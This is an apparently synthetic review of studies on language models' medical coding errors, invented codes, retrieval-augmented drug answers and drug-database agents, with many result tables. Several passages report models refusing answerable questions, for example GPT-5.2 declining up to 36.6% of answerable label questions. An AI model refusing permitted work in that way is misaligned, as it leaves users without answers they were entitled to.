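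ATC codes, RxCUIs and the billing codes that American hospitals use have no check digit, so only a lookup can expose a fake. Without a check digit, a wrong guess is also more likely to match a real entry, especially if most of the available codes are in use. Checking that the code exists will not catch that kind of error.

### The 2024 dispute over medical coding

Soroush and colleagues collected 27,320 billing codes from the records of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. The codes came from ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, the older and current American lists of diagnoses, and from CPT, a list of procedures. In December 2023 the researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B the official description of each code and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best, but it matched fewer than half of the codes in each list.

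| Code system | GPT-4: exact matches | GPT-4's wrong codes that were real codes | Llama 2: exact matches | Llama 2's wrong codes that were real codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM | 45.9% | 97.1% | 1.2% | 54.1% |
| ICD-10-CM | 33.9% | 81.5% | 1.5% | 69.7% |
| CPT | 49.8% | 93.9% | 2.6% | 54.8% |

A filter that rejected every non-existent code would have removed about 3% of GPT-4's ICD-9-CM errors. Errors mostly began after the first three characters, which give the broad category of disease, so the wrong codes were often in the right category. GPT-4 did much better on common codes, matching 75.5–83.5% in a sample that favoured codes in frequent use. This suggests that it had memorised the codes that appear most often in its training text.

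Kwan (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Good Medical Coders, If Provided with Tools*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 ICD-10-CM codes. A search program retrieved the 15 best-matching codes for each description, and the model picked one. GPT-3.5 Turbo got all 100 right with the search and 6 without it.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Kwan's queries read like official descriptions ("Other specified injury of right renal vein, subsequent encounter") and Kwan built the search index from the official file. The search was therefore close to comparing each text with itself, and a program that matched the strings exactly, with no language model, might have done about as well. Doctors do not write like the official descriptions, and Kwan acknowledges that the inputs were simplified and the sample small.

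The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Soroush and colleagues tested what models could recall from memory, and named retrieval and tool use as remedies they had not tested. Kwan tested one of those remedies. Neither paper used real clinical notes, on which Mount Sinai warned that models might do worse.

### Three newer models and 272 discharge summaries

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) used real notes in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. They work at Emtelligent, which sells its own coding system. Their data set has 272 hospital discharge summaries with 78,961 links from phrases to SNOMED CT concepts, but the language models saw only the 68 summaries in the test portion. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in four settings. All three are some way behind the strongest models of late 2026.

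| Setting | What the model received | What it had to return |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle span | The note and the exact phrases to code | A code for every phrase |
| End-to-end | The note | Phrases, their character positions, and codes |
| Mention | The note | Phrases, which occurrence of each it meant, and codes |
| Retrieval | The note, then five candidate concepts per phrase | Phrases, then a choice among the candidates |

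Models count characters badly. In the end-to-end setting, GPT-5.2 scored close to zero for overlap with the correct positions. In the mention setting, the model therefore only quotes the phrase, and a program finds its position.

Born and colleagues counted a code as hallucinated if it was not in the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT. Each cell in the results gives the share of all the codes the model wrote, followed in brackets by the share of its distinct codes.

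| Model | Oracle span | End-to-end | Mention | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% (38.2%) | 12.2% (19.5%) | 13.6% (28.3%) | 0% (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% (34.5%) | 13.6% (42.2%) | 10.9% (24.9%) | 0.003% (0.02%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% (52.5%) | 18.8% (55.0%) | 17.8% (34.5%) | 0.003% (0.02%) |

The two figures differ because models mostly repeat real codes but invent a new fake each time. Suppose a model writes the correct code for high blood pressure 40 times and ten different fakes once each. A fifth of all the codes it wrote are fake, but ten of its eleven distinct codes are fake. The paper's headline range of 20–55% counts distinct codes. Counting every code in the output, roughly one in five to nine is fake.

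Comparing the figures for non-existent and malformed codes shows that 96–99% of the distinct fakes broke SNOMED CT's formatting rules, almost always because the last digit, a check digit, was wrong. Checking that digit would therefore have caught nearly all of them. If models guessed the digit at random, about one fake in ten should pass. Fewer did, perhaps partly because some guesses matched real concepts by chance and were counted as real codes.

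Real codes for the wrong concept were a bigger problem than non-existent codes. In the oracle setting, GPT-5.2 gave the expected code for 29.8% of phrases and a non-existent code for 14.3%. For the other 56% or so, it gave a real code that didn't match the answer key. That share was about 41% for Opus 4.6 and 42% for Sonnet 4.5. A check digit can't catch these errors, and a lookup catches them only if someone compares the code's entry with the phrase.

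The oracle setting was supposed to be the easy one, and Born and colleagues call it paradoxical that models invented more codes when given the correct phrases. A simple explanation may be that the oracle prompt demanded a code for every phrase and gave the model no way to decline. In the mention setting, a model could leave out any phrase it was unsure of, and the best of the three missed nearly half of the phrases. The oracle figures therefore measure how often a model invents a code when it has to answer, while the mention figures also reflect some phrases that models chose to skip.

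### Retired codes, foreign codes and blood tests

Without retrieval, 3.6–4.7% of each model's distinct codes were real codes that SNOMED CT had retired. With retrieval, the share fell to about 0.6%. Web pages and papers rarely state which release a concept number belongs to, so training gives a model little basis for telling retired codes from current ones.

The models also mixed codes from several national and corporate extensions of SNOMED CT. Sonnet 4.5 used ten extensions in the end-to-end setting. Even Opus 4.6, which used only two in the oracle setting, combined codes from Britain's National Health Service with codes from Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. These codes are real and pass a format check, but a hospital that uses the US release may not be able to read the foreign ones. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a vocabulary of laboratory tests, instead of SNOMED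 CT. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it once gave the correct LOINC code and once the code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

Rarity explained almost none of this. The correlation between how common a concept is in hospital notes and how often the models invented a code for it was −0.04, which is statistically detectable but too weak to be useful for prediction. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations of routine blood tests, such as MCH and RDW, which appear in many discharge summaries. This weakens the case for looking up only unusual terms and trusting the model with the rest.

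### Why F1 fell when the invented codes disappeared

Retrieval nearly eliminated non-existent codes because the models could copy a code instead of writing one from memory. They chose from a list of candidates, each shown with its SNOMED CT code, an approach called constrained choice. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 still wrote one non-existent code each, Opus for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and Sonnet for "foot drop", because the prompt asked them to choose from the list but nothing enforced it. A program that rejects any code not on the list would eliminate these errors.

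But the retrieval setting scored much worse than the mention setting on F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's links that are right) with recall (the share of expected links it found).

| Model | Mention: precision | Mention: recall | Mention: F1 | Retrieval: precision | Retrieval: recall | Retrieval: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 45.0% | 55.4% | 15.6% | 23.3% | 18.7% |
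| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.5% | 55.3% | 61.2% | 20.4% | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.2% | 31.8% | 44.1% | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22.1% |

The search is the most likely cause. It converted each phrase into an embedding without the surrounding note and returned the five concepts with the closest full names. "Plt" has little in common with "platelet count" unless the reader knows the abbreviation. If the right concept was not among the five, the model could only pick a wrong one or give the string of zeros that meant "none of these", even if it had memorized the right code, as it might have for high blood pressure.

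Near misses also account for some of the loss. For example, the answer key might list "creatinine measurement, serum" where the search returned "creatinine measurement". When Born and colleagues gave partial credit for concepts with similar meanings, the retrieval setting gained about 30 points on their overlap score, more than any other setting. That gain may be inflated, because the search and the partial credit both used embeddings to measure similarity, which favors a system that picks the nearest embedding.

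The F1 scores are also hard to interpret. Finding a phrase and coding it should be harder than only coding it, yet GPT-5.2's recall in the mention setting (45.0%) is higher than its accuracy in the oracle setting (29.8%), as is Opus 4.6's. Either the team averaged the two scores differently or the mention score gives credit for more than the choice of code. The overlap score compares the text the model assigns to each concept with the text in the answer key. Retrieval improved this score for every model, from 5–9% to 12–15%. The fall in F1 may therefore overstate how much retrieval harmed the coding.

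Three features of the test limit what it implies about medicines. The answer key leaves out drugs and other substances, although the prompts asked for medications, so a correctly coded drug could presumably only count against a model. The team fixed the number of candidates at five and did not tune the search, because they were studying invented codes. They also built the answer key largely with their own product, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove the 13% of links it judged wrong. They acknowledge that this favours their system, which scored 89.9% on F1, and treat that score as a ceiling rather than a fair comparison.

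The bias affects accuracy much more than the counts of fake codes, which depend only on the SNOMED CT release. Accuracy depends heavily on the answer key even for outside systems that cannot invent codes. Amazon's Comprehend Medical scored 0.25% when only its first choice counted and 22.4% when any of its first five did, often because the first choice was slightly broader or narrower than the code in the key.

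### What a model adds to a search engine

A better search should help, and de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, tested how much it can do alone. They used ICPC-2, a primary care classification with about 1,300 categories, and 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a real ICPC-2 search engine. Their engine searched 73,563 entries, including everyday phrases and abbreviations as well as official titles. Each of 33 models received an expression with the top 10 to 200 results and had to choose one code or return an empty answer.

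Always taking the first search result, with no language model, gave an F1 of 0.804. The best models, GPT-4.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.87. Five of the smallest models did worse than the search engine alone. When the team counted only the expressions for which the search found a relevant code, scores rose by at most about four points, so a perfect search would not have eliminated the errors. Invalid codes almost disappeared, as they did for Born and colleagues.

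The models were bad at leaving an answer blank when no code fit. One user had typed only "inguinal", which refers to the groin but doesn't name a problem, so the correct answer was blank. With 100 results, o3 found 96.5% of the available codes, but about a fifth of the codes it gave were wrong. GPT-4o left more answers blank. With ten results, its precision was among the highest of the 33 models, but its F1 was below the search engine's because blanks count as misses. A model can therefore get a better F1 by guessing than by admitting doubt, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe.

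### A tool call for medication names

Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested lookup on drugs in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*. The task was to match terms to concepts in OMOP, a common format that lets researchers pool health records from many hospitals. OMOP has its own number for every concept, including those it takes from RxNorm. The model, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, first works out what to search for, so that "CP" becomes "chest pain". It then uses a tool call to search Athena, the online catalogue of OMOP concepts, and picks one of the results. The prompt includes instructions not to invent numbers and to prefer RxNorm for drugs.

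In the first test, the system succeeded on all 48 medication terms with the tool and on none when given the same prompt without it. Without the tool, the model gave a number that did not exist for five terms (10.4%). For the other 43, it gave a real number that belonged to a different concept from the one it named. OMOP numbers are plain integers with no check digit, and checking whether each number existed would have caught only the five.

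The test counted an answer as a success if the number was real and matched the name given with it, even if it was the wrong concept for the term. Athena returns numbers and names together, so a model that copies a result can hardly fail. The contrast of 100% with 0% therefore shows that these models could copy OMOP numbers reliably but could not recall them. It does not show that the tool made the coding perfect.

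A second test asked whether the concepts were right. Two experts scored mappings for 150 terms from a Texas health system's database, covering drugs, procedures and measurements, and compared them with the mappings that staff had already put into use. The tool-using model returned a valid concept for all 150 terms, and staff had managed 142. On those 142, the scores were:

| Score | Model with the tool | Staff |
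|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 99 (69.7%) | 91 (64.1%) |
| Reasonable or usable | 31 (21.8%) | 16 (11.3%) |
| Completely wrong | 12 (8.5%) | 35 (24.6%) |

So 8.5% of the model's mappings were real codes for the wrong thing, and all of them would have counted as successes in the first test. The model still did clearly better than the staff, although only one expert judged each term, and the judges were among the study's authors.

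These scores leave out the eight terms that staff could not map. Staff may have overlooked a suitable concept, or OMOP may not have a good one. If OMOP has none, even a valid code is a mistake, and the tool-using system's perfect rate of valid answers would partly reflect the tendency, also seen in the ICPC-2 test, to give a code rather than return nothing.

### Down the ATC tree

ATC allows a different kind of constrained choice because its codes form a tree. In a method that Chen and colleagues published in December 2024, the model picks from lists shown by a program instead of writing a code from memory. It first chooses one of the 14 main groups, then one of that group's subgroups, and so on until its fifth choice identifies a single substance. The lists average about five options and never exceed 37. The model cannot invent a code, but it also cannot go back, so a wrong first choice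 makes every later choice wrong.

They tested it on names of products sold in Canada, on the brand names in the RABBITS set, and on 200 short prescription notes from Ontario, such as "Senna, if no BM X 2 days". The shares of exact seven-character matches were:

| Model | Canadian products | RABBITS brands | Ontario notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 39.4% | Not tested, for privacy |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3% | 19.8% | 49.4% |
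| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training on drug names and codes | 60.5% | 26.4% | 53.1% |

The Ontario column covers the 166 notes that an expert could code to a single substance. The expert could not determine even the main group for 20 of the other notes. The prompt required the model to pick one of the options, so the model could not report that a note was too vague.

All three models are old, and the method probably understates what a current model could do, but the variation in the results is still useful. Chen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B with three versions of the lists: bare codes such as A12AA01, codes with the name of each option ("calcium phosphate"), and codes with a definition from a large medical thesaurus in place of the name.

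| What the options showed | Canadian products | RABBITS brands |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 40.0% | 8.4% |
| Code and name | 60.3% | 19.8% |
| Code and definition | 61.2% | 20.4% |

With bare codes, the model had to recall what each one stood for, and it recalled enough to get 40% of the Canadian products right. Adding names raised this by 20 points, and adding definitions raised it by less than one point more. At the first step, the model chose the right main group slightly more often with bare codes than with names, for 89.2% of Canadian products against 87.1%, and for 72.0% of RABBITS brands against 71.2%.

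The larger difference is in the names. In the Canadian data, 43.0% of product names contain the generic name or form part of it, compared with 1.4% in RABBITS. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models were coding from knowledge of generic names and understood little about the products. If so, high scores on the Canadian data come partly from reading the generic name in the product name, much like the reliance on class stems that Mo and colleagues measured.

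The arithmetic supports only part of that conclusion. Even if GPT-4o got every overlapping Canadian name right, those names would account for only 43.0 of its 78.4 points, so it must have got at least 62% of the remaining names right. On RABBITS it got 39.4%. GPT-4o must therefore have known many Canadian brands that give no hint of their ingredient, and the RABBITS brands must be harder for some other reason, perhaps because they are less familiar.

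*RxScribe Bench* found that newer models still have trouble identifying the ingredients of brands in Indian prescriptions. A list of ATC options does not help with this, because the model has to know what the product is before it can choose. All three of Chen and colleagues' conditions added information about the options but not about the product. RxNorm links US brands to their ingredients, so a system could look up the brand and then let the model choose among ATC codes.

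## Drug questions answered with and without a source

Matching a brand name to its RxNorm entry identifies the drug a question is about but does not show whether an answer about that drug is true. Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues (2025), in *DrugRAG*, gave ten models 141 questions from a pharmacy exam course and found that several kept confusing Tavist (clemastine) with Tavist ND (loratadine). RxNorm is designed to prevent that mistake. The researchers considered using it as a source for their own system but rejected it because it maps names and synonyms and offers no guidance on treatment.

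Almost no experiment tests RxNorm or ATC alone on questions about what a drug does. The sources tested are usually graphs of curated facts or the text of drug labels, and any terminology only helps to find the right entry. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026), for example, describes an assistant that builds patient groups from British health records. Its optional lookup tool searches the vocabularies behind the OMOP concept numbers, which lets the assistant connect "ozempic" with semaglutide.

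Finding the right drug is easier than finding the right information about it. In *Tool Calling*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2024) had models turn 300 simulated consultations into searches of a database of 42,764 medicines. With their best model, the first search result was the right medicine in 65.7% of cases, but the right part of that medicine's entry, such as its contraindications, in only 27.3%. GPT-3.5 did about as well (63.7% and 27.0%). These are old models, and the researchers did not test them without the database.

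### Facts from a graph

BioThings Explorer lets a program query 61 biomedical databases as if they were one graph. Each node is something such as a drug, a gene or a disease, and each edge is a relation between two nodes. In *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks*, Joy and Su (2025) used it to supply facts to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in a system they call BTE-RAG.

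Suppose the question is which gene matters most in how a certain drug treats a certain disease. The drug and disease names both come with standard identifiers. The program sends each identifier to the service and requests every gene connected to it. The service returns the matching nodes and edges, along with the database each edge came from. The program rewrites each edge as a sentence, such as "drug X inhibits gene Y", and places the sentences in the prompt with the question.

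Joy and Su made their questions from DrugMechDB, a curated set of 5,666 pathways showing how drugs act on diseases. They removed one step from a pathway and asked the model to supply it. Gene names are standardised, so they required an exact match for genes. For metabolites and drugs, they compared embeddings of the model's answer and the correct one. The figures below count answers with a similarity of at least 0.90.

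| Task | Questions | GPT-4o mini, alone and with the graph | GPT-4o, alone and with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the gene involved | 798 | 51.0%, 75.8% | 69.8%, 78.6% |
| Name the metabolite affected | 201 | 28, 51 close matches | 30, 53 close matches |
| Name a drug, given the disease and a biological process | 842 | Slight rise in close matches | 129, 144 close matches |

On the gene task, the graph corrected 245 of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers (63%) and 119 of GPT-4o's (about half). The net gains imply that each model also lost roughly 50 answers it had got right without the graph. GPT-4o gained less overall because it had fewer errors to correct and the graph corrected a smaller share of them.

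The metabolite figures come from a strict filter that kept only the 20% of sentences most similar to the question, although both models had at least 40 close matches at every setting. The best result was only about a quarter of the 201 questions.

The graph barely changed results on the drug task. For about the first 600 questions, ranked by score, the results with and without it were nearly identical. One likely reason is that the answer key lists only one drug per question, although many drugs can treat a common disease through the same process, so another valid drug can score as badly as a useless one. The drug task also needed much more context than the metabolite task. Removing over 40% of the retrieved sentences erased the graph's advantage, whereas the metabolite task kept most of its gain with 90% removed.

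Because the identifiers were already attached, a model could not look up the wrong drug, a common error in the coding tests. Joy and Su built a module that picks out drugs and diseases from free text, but they did not use it in these tests. They also limited the drug task to drugs with an identifier from DrugBank or MeSH, and DrugBank is one of the databases in the graph. The gains therefore show what curated facts add when the drug is already correctly identified and the graph covers it.

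### Exam questions with added facts

In *Semantic Clinical Artificial Intelligence vs Native Large Language Model Performance*, Elkin, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a search system on SNOMED CT, RxNorm and facts that a program had extracted from drug labels, guidelines, the medical literature and other references. Each fact was a triple, such as "penicillin treats pneumococcal pneumonia". The program coded each exam question, found related codes, retrieved the triples attached to them and turned these into English sentences for the prompt.

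The researchers tested three Llama models on 313 public sample questions from the three parts of the US medical licensing exam. Adding up the parts gives these totals:

| Model | Right without added facts | Right with added facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 138 (44.1%) | 178 (56.9%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 258 (82.4%) | 274 (87.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 265 (84.7%) | 283 (90.4%) |

Scores rose in all nine comparisons, each of one model on one part of the exam, and five of the increases were statistically significant. Elkin and colleagues also report a lower rate of "confabulation", but they use the word for any wrong answer, so this is the same result expressed as errors.

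The paper's worked example raises a doubt about where the gain came from. A young woman has urinary symptoms whenever she is about to fly, and the right answer is behavioural therapy. Llama 2 chose reassurance on its own and behavioural therapy when given the triples. The quoted triples, that urinalysis can detect crystals in the urine and that oral contraceptives can stop periods, are irrelevant to the choice. The full list was longer and may have included something useful. The study had no condition with irrelevant triples, so it can't separate the effect of better facts from the effect of a longer or different prompt. It also can't isolate RxNorm's contribution, because all the sources were added together.

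In Kazemzadeh and colleagues' system, OpenAI's o3 model reduces each pharmacy question to three to six key terms, and a commercial service called Medical Chat returns up to 200 words on the drugs involved. Medical Chat uses a language model to gather and condense its references, so the evidence is neither a terminology nor raw label text.

| Model | Alone | With evidence | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
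|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% | 42 | 10 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% | 30 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% | 22 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% | 35 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% | 28 | 15 |

The gains for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 141 questions. Some of the improvement may come from o3, which chose what to search for and scored 89% on the same questions alone. The researchers tested the system only on models that scored 75% or less alone, so they did not test GPT-5 (92%) or Claude Opus 4.5 (87%) with the evidence. Even Gemini 3 Pro with the evidence scored lower than GPT-5 without it.

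### One passage, the whole label, or memory

Drug labels are the most direct source for doses and warnings. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build 17,223 questions from 700 labels. Of these questions, 9,888 can be answered from one section of a label, 3,400 require two sections, and 3,935 have no answer in the label. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the questions, and programs and language models filtered them. FDA reviewers judged the relevance of a sample of 50.

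Each of ten models answered from memory, with only the passage that the question came from, and with the whole label. In the whole-label condition, the model also had to cite the passages it used. Results for five of the models, as percentages correct, were:

| Model | One section: memory | One section: right passage | One section: whole label | Two sections: memory | Two sections: right passages | Two sections: whole label |
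|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 0.3 | 66.8 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 44.2 | 82.2 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3 | 81.0 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 80.5 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 81.7 | 54.1 | 45.2 | 80.6 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.9 | 79.4 | 56.2 | 39.3 | 72.8 | 42.7 |

For single-section questions, having the right passage matters more than model size. Llama 3.1 8B could answer almost none of these questions from memory, but it nearly matched GPT-5.2 when given the passage.

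The drop of about 27 points on single-section questions when models get the whole label probably has several causes. One seems to be the difficulty of finding the right passage in the label. Xiong and colleagues mostly attribute the drop to this, and accuracy did fall as labels got longer (a rank correlation of −0.57). But the average label has only about 7,700 tokens, a small fraction of what current models can accept, so this difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

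Wrongly declining to answer is the largest of these. With the whole label, GPT-5.2 refused 20.7% of the answerable single-section questions and 36.6% of the two-section ones. Its accuracy on two-section questions was 39 points lower with the whole label than with the right passages, so refusals alone could account for most of that drop. They may also explain why GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored higher on these questions from memory than with the whole label.

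The answer key probably widens the gap too. Each reference answer comes from one or two short passages, but labels often repeat a fact elsewhere in more detail, so a model that reads the whole label can be marked wrong for giving a fuller answer. The automated grading was also strict. In a check of 19 single-section answers, the grading model accepted only 8 of the 12 that people accepted. The gap between passage and label scores is best read as an upper limit on how much these models lose by searching a long document.

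Xiong and colleagues made questions unanswerable by inserting a medical term that appears nowhere in the label. One question asked about monitoring BNP, a heart-failure marker, in patients taking a product called New Day. Nine of the ten models declined at least 96% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 declined 77.4% of the time, but it also had the lowest rate of wrong refusals (11.1% of single-section questions). Xiong and colleagues count every answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination, although some of Opus's answers could be true facts from memory. Such answers would still be a fault in a regulator's office, because nobody could trace them to the label.

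The study also tested search programs for finding the right passages. Keyword search ranked the needed passage first for 55.8% of single-section questions, compared with 42.3% for a general embedding search, and an even mix of the two reached 58.0%. Labels use fixed headings and exact drug names, which favours matching words over matching meaning. The mix found 80.8% of the needed passages within its top ten results. No model answered questions from those results, so the study doesn't show how ordinary RAG would have compared with supplying the whole label.

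### Benefits are easier to remember than limits

Language models recall some kinds of drug facts more reliably than others. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared indications (the conditions a drug treats) with contraindications (the conditions that rule out its use). For example, ciprofloxacin treats bacterial infections, but people with myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease, should not take it.

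One study took three indications and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a graph of curated medical facts, and checked whether ordinary text named the disease. Wikipedia's article on the drug named 20.3% of the indications and 9.8% of the contraindications. The odds of being named were 0.203/0.797 = 0.255 for an indication and 0.098/0.902 = 0.109 for a contraindication, a ratio of about 2.3. Comparing each drug only with itself, so that famous drugs with long articles don't distort the result, gives 2.43. PubMed abstracts had a ratio of 2.77, even though half of the search for them targeted harms. FDA labels showed no such gap, naming 23.7% of indications and 22.9% of contraindications for the 472 drugs that had one.

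Those low figures for labels partly reflect how PrimeKG records diseases. It may list "adult-onset myasthenia gravis" where a label has only "myasthenia gravis". The label's "Contraindications" section named just 2.6% of the contraindications. Most of the rest were in warnings and in advice for particular groups of patients, so a program that fetched only that section would miss them.

Rayeed and colleagues then asked Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to pick the right disease from five options, without any source. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% for the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) to 49.8% for the largest (14 billion). Accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size, compared with 20% for guessing. In a harder version with closely related diseases and a "not enough information" option, Granite-3.1-8B correctly answered 58.7% of indication questions but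 only 12.8% of contraindication questions, mainly because it declined to answer two thirds of the latter.

The paper concludes that models fail on safety questions because the text they learn from lacks the facts. That can't be the whole explanation, because on facts that Wikipedia does name, the 14B model still scored 84.2% for indications and only 40.0% for contraindications. The paper suggests that articles state a drug's uses prominently and bury its warnings in lists, which is plausible, but the models' training text couldn't be inspected. No model larger than 14B was tested.

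Averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, passages that named the right disease raised accuracy by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications. Passages that didn't mention the disease lowered accuracy by 8.9 and 11.3 points respectively, because the models more often chose "not enough information", which is the answer a careful reader of the passage would give.

They advise using the drug label for safety questions and general text for questions about benefits. Replacing a passage of general text with one from the label raised accuracy on contraindications from 40.0% to 55.8% for the 135 of 346 questions where the label named the condition. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points on the other 211, so the average gain over all the safety questions was only about 3 points. For questions about benefits, switching to the label would have lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

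The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers extracted the general-text passages from around any mention of the right disease or its family. A program could do the same when a patient asks whether ciprofloxacin is safe with myasthenia gravis, but not when a patient asks who should avoid ciprofloxacin, because then the disease is the answer.

### Agents that query drug databases

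In the experiments so far, the researchers decided what to fetch, whereas an agent decides for itself over several tool calls. In *TxAgent*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 378,027 examples of choosing and using 211 tools, most of which query FDA labels or Open Targets, a database of links between drugs, genes and diseases. When asked for the dose of Kisunla, an Alzheimer's drug approved in 2024, the agent calls a dosage function that returns text from the FDA's records, then uses that text to write its answer.

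Gao and colleagues' main test has 3,168 multiple-choice questions on drugs approved in 2024, after the base model's training text ended. TxAgent answered 93.8% correctly, GPT-4o 76.4% and Llama 3.1 70B 75.1%, but these models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the source. A better comparison keeps the agent and replaces the databases with a language model that imitates their replies. TxAgent's accuracy then fell to 72.7% with GPT-4o as the imitator and to 68.7% with Llama 3.1 8B. Searching in steps therefore helps little without real records, at least for new drugs. Gao and colleagues wrote both the training questions and the test questions from FDA labels, which the agent could also open during the test.

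The researchers also changed how the questions referred to the drug. TxAgent scored 93.6% with brand names and 93.7% with generic names, so it did not have the weakness that swapping brand and generic names had exposed in other models in 2024. The 626 questions that replaced the name with a description of the drug's uses, mechanism and interactions were much harder. For these, the researchers scored the answer and the drug's identity separately, and accepted any drug that fitted the description.

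| Model | Right answer | Right drug | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxAgent | 90.4% | 60.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 55.8% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.3% | 23.6% | 20.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B chose the right answer more than three times as often as it named the right drug. The description and the answer options together must often reveal the right answer, much as an ending like -cillin does. Scoring only the answers would make the three models look almost equal, though one of them usually named the wrong drug or none. Naming the right drug matters most for an agent, which has to look it up by name.

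Other teams have since examined TxAgent in CURE-Bench, a 2025 competition. Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *MedAI*, gave several other models the same text that TxAgent had fetched in one run. Overall, the models did worse without that text. With it, models as small as Gemma 3 4B did well, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models beat TxAgent. Rearranging the answer options also tended to lower scores, so accuracy depended partly on the position of the right option.

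The same team reports that TxAgent repeatedly misnamed parameters and had to repeat the call, chose a poor function when a better one was available, and called functions that returned nothing useful. They added a tool that fetches complete drug labels from DailyMed, the National Library of Medicine's collection, and accuracy rose. Models also need training to use the tools. According to *CureAgent* (2025), general open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B often scored below 30% on CURE-Bench, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

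*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, DrugClaw, that identifies a drug before looking up facts about it. It first looks up the drug's name in a table built from RxNorm, DrugBank synonyms and other lists, so that "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" lead to the same record. It then queries up to 57 sources, including FDA labels and side-effect reports. On 3,772 questions, two versions of DrugClaw running on GPT-5-mini scored 0.656 and 0.685 out of 1, while GPT-5-mini alone scored 0.268 and the larger GPT-5 alone scored 0.401. Access to tools was not enough by itself, since GPT-5-mini with ToolUniverse, the toolbox behind TxAgent, scored 0.146 and declined to answer 88% of the questions.

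Those scores overstate DrugClaw's lead. The grading model returned no usable verdict for 30% of the simpler version's answers and 47% of the more elaborate version's, and Wang and colleagues left these answers out. Counting them as wrong would lower the scores to about 0.46 and 0.36, putting the elaborate version below GPT-5 alone. The other five systems lost few answers this way. The questions also favour DrugClaw over any system with different sources, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them from records in databases that DrugClaw can query.

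The team ran the same systems on 751 US licensing questions that mention a drug. GPT-5-mini answered 88.4% correctly alone and 92.0% as part of DrugClaw, whose lead over the best rival system was within the margin of error. These questions mostly test widely taught pharmacology, so a database can add less than it can on a question about how many reports of one side effect the FDA has received.

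## Expert evaluation and pooled reviews of retrieval in medicine

A score for the final answer doesn't show whether the search missed the relevant passage or the model received it and ignored it. To separate these failures, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 doctors and medical students check each stage of an ordinary RAG system, making 80,482 judgements on 800 answers. A later revision added newer models. The system searched medical text, not a drug terminology, so any lesson for RxNorm or ATC is an inference.

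### Where the evidence went missing

The team took 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation site and half in the style of the US licensing exam. Each has a list of facts that an adequate answer should include, about ten on average and 1,925 in all. Doctors had already marked these facts for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o picked them out of expert explanations, and it agreed with a medical student on 80.9% of a sample.

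GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered every question twice, once from memory and once with 16 retrieved passages in the prompt. The passages came from 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, 18 textbooks, a clinical reference work and a set of guidelines, but no drug labels. The search program, MedCPT, ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. Medical students compared every passage with every must-have fact and traced the answers' references back to the passages. Residents and clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

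| What the annotators measured | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that support at least one must-have fact | 22% | 22% |
| Must-have facts found somewhere in the 16 passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Relevant passages that the answer cited | 49% | 28% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Must-have facts found in the cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |

The first two rows are the same for both models because both received the same passages. The shares of passages come from the paper's first version. The shares of facts come from the revision, which raised the figure in the second row from 33%.

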